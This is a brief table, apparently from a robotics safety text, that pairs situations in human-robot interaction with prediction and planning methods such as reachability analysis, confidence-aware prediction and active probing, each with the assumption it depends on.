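| A few possible intents, and a person who can answer | Calibrated intent sets with requests for help | The list of intents is complete |
| Unfamiliar behaviour close to a robot that can stop quickly | Reachability analysis | The limits on human speed are right, and stopping is safe |
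| A person who keeps departing from the model | Confidence-aware prediction | The first surprise comes early enough to react |
| Known dangers, but little time to compute | RAP | The original forecaster can generate the danger |
| Unclear intent, and room for a small, safe movement | Active probing | People respond roughly as the model predicts |
| Conditions that differ from the recordings by a limited amount | Ambiguity set | The radius ρ covers the difference |
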